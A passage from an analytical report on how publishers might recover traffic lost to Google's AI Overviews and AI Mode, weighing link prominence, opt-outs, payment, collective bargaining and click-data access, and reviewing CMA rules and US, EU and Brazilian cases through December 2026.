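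Google supports the first claim with Reid's statement that people use an AI answer as an overview and then click to learn more. The objection is that many people want only the answer. Even with AI Overviews hidden, half of all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment ended without an outbound click. People probably do click to learn more when they wonder why a company's shares fell, but not when they check the boiling point of ethanol. Google decides when the Dive deeper section appears, so it could show the section only for searches like the one about shares.

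Google's evidence for the second claim is its early test of subscription labels, for which it gave no figures. The small share of clicks that cited links brought in early 2026 is evidence against the claim. Agarwal and Sen still include "substantially more prominent" source links among the designs worth trying. They add that anyone designing a remedy should ask whether people are likely to use the links, as well as whether the links exist.

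The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, proposed that Google should credit any page that made a "significant contribution" to an AI answer. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google replied that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, and that publishers could end up with fewer clicks. A loss of clicks is plausible if the list of links is very long, but Google's claim fits poorly with Reid's argument that sites have more chances of a click when people see more links.

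The third claim has the least public support. Google came closest to supporting it in its 2024 statement about links within AI Overviews, but that statement gave no figures and may have left out clicks that other links lost.

On the fourth claim, Google says visits from AI search are of higher quality, again without data. The Wikipedia study's estimate of lost advertising income works out at roughly 0.9 to 3.1 cents a visit. At that rate, if Dive deeper added two clicks per 100 AI Mode searches (an invented figure), a million searches would bring publishers 20,000 visits worth about $180 to $620. The 17 extra clicks per 100 needed to match an ordinary results page would be worth about $1,500 to $5,300 for the same million searches.

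Subscriptions could make a visit worth much more. If one visitor in 2,000 bought a $100 subscription, each visit would bring in another five cents on average, which is more than it earns from advertising. The same link could therefore be valuable to a newspaper with a paywall and nearly worthless to a blog funded by ads.

### The alternatives

The other remedies raise similar questions: who gains, what users lose, and whether a publisher can use the remedy without waiting for others.

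| Remedy | Who gains | Cost to users | Can one publisher use it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prominent links | Publishers whose articles Google selects | Small, unless links crowd the answer | No, Google controls the design |
| Opt-out | Mainly publishers with material nobody else has | Poorer AI answers if many leave | Yes, but often at a loss |
| Payment | Mainly large publishers, unless a regulator sets the terms | None directly | Only if Google wants its content enough to pay |
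| Collective bargaining | Members, especially small ones | Poorer AI answers if talks fail | No |
| Access to click data | All publishers, indirectly | Small, if the data protect privacy | Yes for its own clicks, no for the overall effect |

### The problem with opting out alone

A publisher that opts out gives up its links in AI answers, but the answers still appear because Google can write them from other sites. Radsch concludes that letting publishers opt out one at a time will do little to reverse the damage. Agarwal and Sen overstate their own result when they say that a publisher is unlikely to receive any traffic from a search with an AI Overview, whether it opts in or out, since websites still received 37 clicks per 100 such searches. But they are right that opting out doesn't remove the cause of the loss.

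A simplified example shows the difficulty. Imagine that ten equally popular newspapers cover the same story and share all the outbound clicks from searches about it. Google needs only one of them to write an AI Overview. At the rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, with 7% or 8% of clicks coming from cited links, each newspaper could expect the following:

| What the newspapers do | Clicks per 100 searches for one newspaper |
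|---|---|
| All ten stay in | 3.7 |
| This newspaper opts out alone | 3.4 |
| All ten opt out and the AI Overview disappears | 6.2 |
| The other nine opt out and this one stays in | 6.0 to 6.4 |

A newspaper that opts out alone loses its share of the cited links and gains nothing. All ten newspapers would do much better if they opted out together, but the arrangement would be fragile because the only one to stay would have the cited links to itself and get about as many clicks as it would by leaving. If a redesign doubled the clicks on cited links without taking any from ordinary results, that newspaper would get between 8.6 and 9.3 clicks. Better links could therefore make a joint opt-out harder to maintain.

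The example assumes that the newspapers are interchangeable. A newspaper with an exclusive interview has more bargaining power, because Google can't get the full interview elsewhere, although other sites may report the main quotations.

According to the CMA's summary of Google's replies, Google argued that because publishers can opt out, it has "every incentive" to fix systematic factual errors, and that the opt-out strengthens its existing incentive to credit sources. The replies, as the regulator summarises them, don't directly address what happens to a publisher that opts out while others stay in. In its defence against Penske Media, a magazine publisher, Google argued that publishers can always opt out of indexing, according to Search Engine Journal. Google says using the newer AI opt-out doesn't affect a site's ranking.

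The argument about incentives works only if enough publishers leave to make Google's answers noticeably worse, and losing one newspaper in ten would not do that. A publisher that leaves the index altogether also loses its ordinary search traffic. The promise about ranking is more useful, but the listing it protects may still appear below an AI Overview.

The CMA accepted part of the objection. It extended the opt-out to every publisher whose content Google's AI features show to people in Britain, wherever the publisher is based. Otherwise, publishers that opted out might have lost readers to rivals that couldn't. They could still lose readers to rivals that choose not to opt out. The CMA also required controls for individual pages, so that a newspaper could withhold its exclusives without opting out the rest of its site. It expects more publishers to use the opt-out as a result, which would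 put more pressure on Google.

There is some sign that publishers want to opt out. In May 2026, The Next Web's *Google's AI Overviews killed 58 per cent of publisher clicks* reported that a third of publishers in a survey intended to block AI Overviews once they could. MediaCat's *Study* later reported that many British publishers had blocked them. Neither article gives the share of British news that these publishers produce, which would matter more than the number of publishers.

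Agarwal and Sen warn that users might get worse AI answers if many good publishers left. Google told the CMA that page-level controls could also make search inconsistent and confusing. But users may lose little from seeing fewer AI Overviews, because participants in the experiment rated search about equally with and without them.

Many publishers instead asked the CMA for separate Google crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves rather than trust Google to respect a setting. The CMA judged this about as effective as better controls but more expensive. If a publisher blocked the AI crawler, the AI answer would still appear, without that publisher's content.

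### Payment and collective bargaining

Payment could compensate publishers for lost visits, for example through a fee each time an AI answer cites a page. To replace the advertising income from the 25 clicks lost per 100 searches that show an AI Overview, publishers would need 23 to 78 cents, at 0.9 to 3.1 cents a visit. If each AI Overview cited five pages, the fee would be about 0.05 to 0.16 cents per citation.

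Agarwal and Sen consider such a fee a possible intermediate remedy, but an insufficient one if publishers need visits to build relationships with readers. The fee would also exclude some sites that lose clicks, such as one that ranks first but isn't cited. And it would give Google a reason to cite fewer pages, which would work against efforts to increase the number of links.

A licence, under which Google pays an agreed sum to use a publisher's content, avoids the last problem. Agarwal and Sen object that it can replace advertising income more easily than subscriptions, reader data or a well-known name. Publishers could become heavily dependent on Google, which Agarwal and Sen think may explain why Reddit has hesitated to renew its licence. They also expect large publishers to negotiate better deals than small ones, so licensing could concentrate money among the companies that already have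 the most influence.

Setting a price is also difficult. Publishers struggle to determine what their content is worth for AI, said Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer and co-founder of the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, according to MediaCat. He called Britain's rules a first step because they give publishers no way to earn money. Prices paid by other AI companies might serve as a guide. At a hearing in its lawsuit, Penske named OpenAI and Perplexity as companies that pay for content Google gets free, according to posts by Jason Kint, who attended. Kint is not a neutral observer, since he runs a trade association for publishers.

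The CMA says the opt-out will strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals with Google. That is true of a publisher whose absence would hurt Google. In the example of the ten newspapers, however, a newspaper that threatened to leave would be worse off if it did, and Google would have little reason to pay it.

Collective bargaining addresses this weakness. If all ten newspapers could credibly threaten to leave together, they could demand that Google pay each of them at least the value of the 2.5 clicks per 100 searches it would gain if they all left. Small publishers would benefit most because Google can ignore them individually. The group would be hard to hold together, though, because a newspaper that stayed while the others left would get all the cited links. Rivals that agree to withhold their product may also breach competition law, so they would normally need legal permission.

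A legal right to payment may not be enough either. In a response to the CMA's consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen pointed to the European Union's copyright directive, which let publishers withhold their content or demand a fee for it. They argued that publishers' weak bargaining position had undermined that right, and proposed mandatory licensing instead. Under mandatory licensing, publishers would not need to threaten to withdraw their content, but someone would still have to set the price.

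Other respondents asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA decided to see first whether the opt-out helps publishers secure fair pay, and said it would bring forward further measures "if needed".

### Access to Google's click data

Publishers need data to judge every other remedy, though data alone bring no visits. The CMA requires Google to give each publisher its impressions, clicks and click-through rate in AI search features, separately from the figures for Search as a whole.

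Many publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google objected that people move between the two during the same search, and that separate figures would fluctuate too much to be useful. The CMA didn't require the split, so a publisher in Britain has no right to figures for AI Mode alone or for its "Dive deeper" links.

The CMA required Google to indicate whether a visit came from an AI feature or from the rest of Search. It rejected Google's argument that publishers already had the tools to judge the quality of their visits. Knowing which visits came from AI features, a newspaper can use its own records to see whether those visitors subscribe more or less often than others. It could then test Google's claim about quality without relying on Google's definition of quality.

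Neither kind of data can show whether clicks are additional, because that requires a randomised test. Radsch argues for mandatory data access because Google knows so much more than publishers. The CMA can legally demand information from Google, so in principle it could ask for unpublished results of such a test.

The CMA plans to use click and referral data to assess whether its rules help publishers keep their traffic. To judge whether Google credits sources properly, it may measure how many links AI answers contain and how often those links appear. A row of links at the bottom of every answer would look like progress on these link measures even if nobody scrolled down to it.

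### The legal position in December 2026

Of the main cases and investigations, only the British one has led to rules on links in AI answers, and those rules don't require the links to be prominent.

The UK's CMA imposed its requirement on 3 June 2026. Many publishers and other respondents had asked it to set a minimum standard or require "prominent" attribution. It declined, arguing that people can reasonably disagree about the best design and that prescribing one could make search worse or hold back innovation. Google must instead take "reasonable steps" to credit content clearly and accurately, and give users "a clear means to access" it.

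This duty covers content that Google uses in an answer. A Dive deeper link to an article that Google didn't use presumably wouldn't help fulfil it, but an inline link to a source would. Google has until 3 December 2026 to comply, with three more months for page-level controls (CMA, 2026). It must report on compliance every six months in the first year.

Google started rolling out Dive deeper shortly before that deadline, but the timing doesn't show that the rules caused the launch. In May, The Next Web interpreted Dive deeper's predecessor as a "tactical concession" to publishers, but didn't cite any statement from Google about its motives.

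In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google let publishers opt out of individual products. He was ruling in the US search monopoly case, which the Justice Department and a group of states brought over Google's deals to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Mehta gave two reasons in *United States of America v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He had heard no testimony from any publisher, and "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". The proposed remedy also fell outside the case, because the illegal conduct involved Google's contracts with distributors, not its treatment of publishers.

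Agarwal and Sen's experiment supplies some of the missing evidence, as Radsch points out, but it doesn't address the second reason. Agarwal and Sen also write in their article that the experiment doesn't establish an antitrust violation.

Link prominence wasn't an issue in the publisher part of the ruling. Mehta refused to make Google offer users a choice of search engines, partly because courts should avoid dictating product design. A request for larger links or links placed higher on the page would probably meet the same objection. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026.

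Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025, arguing that Google forces publishers to supply content for AI answers as a condition of appearing in search. Google denied coercing publishers and called AI Overviews a lawful product improvement, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren't Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026). At a hearing, Mehta reportedly said that the situation "all seems really unfair", and Search Engine Journal suggested the case might survive.

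Judge Mehta dismissed Penske Media's lawsuit against Google over AI search summaries on 30 September 2026. Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, reports that he wrote that publishers had only an expectation of receiving traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement". The unwritten bargain behind search was therefore too informal to support this claim. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*, quotes Mehta as adding that he did not treat the publishers' alleged harms "lightly".

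The ruling also covered a similar suit by the education company Chegg. According to 久遠's *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (2026), Mehta found that the companies hadn't shown that AI Overviews was a separate product that Google had tied to search, and that they had defined the relevant market too vaguely. He didn't examine their claims under state law. None of these grounds concerns how prominent links are. A news search in early December found no report of an appeal.

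In March, Mehta had already dismissed a third suit brought by the owners of local news outlets in Arkansas and Mississippi. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reports that he found the owners lacked standing and hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news.

The European Commission opened an investigation into Google in December 2025 and was still pursuing it in November 2026, according to Radsch. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) explains that the Commission is concerned Google may have used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate compensation or a chance to refuse. The Commission's stated concerns don't include link prominence. Google has since made its opt-out available worldwide, which partly addresses the concern about refusal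 but not the one about compensation.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, voted on 23 April 2026 to move from a preliminary inquiry, opened in 2019, to formal proceedings. Reuters' *Brazil regulator approves deeper probe into Google's news content use* (2026) says CADE's members cited changes in Google's conduct since 2019. CADE's notice (2026) describes an investigation into possible abuse of a dominant position, not a finding that Google broke the law.

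CADE's *Voto Processo Administrativo* (2026) proposes a five-part test: whether publishers depend on Google, what condition Google imposes on them, whether that condition is unfair, whether it causes or risks harm, and whether Google has an objective justification. The test applies to AI Overviews and to the older text extracts in search results. It doesn't mention prominent links, though they could conceivably bear on harm if Google showed that they restored visits. *Brazil's Competition Watchdog Opens Google Probe Over Publisher Pay* (Martins, 2026) reports that the investigation will also consider whether outlets that opt out of AI Overviews lose visibility. A finding on that point would help a publisher decide whether to opt out alone.
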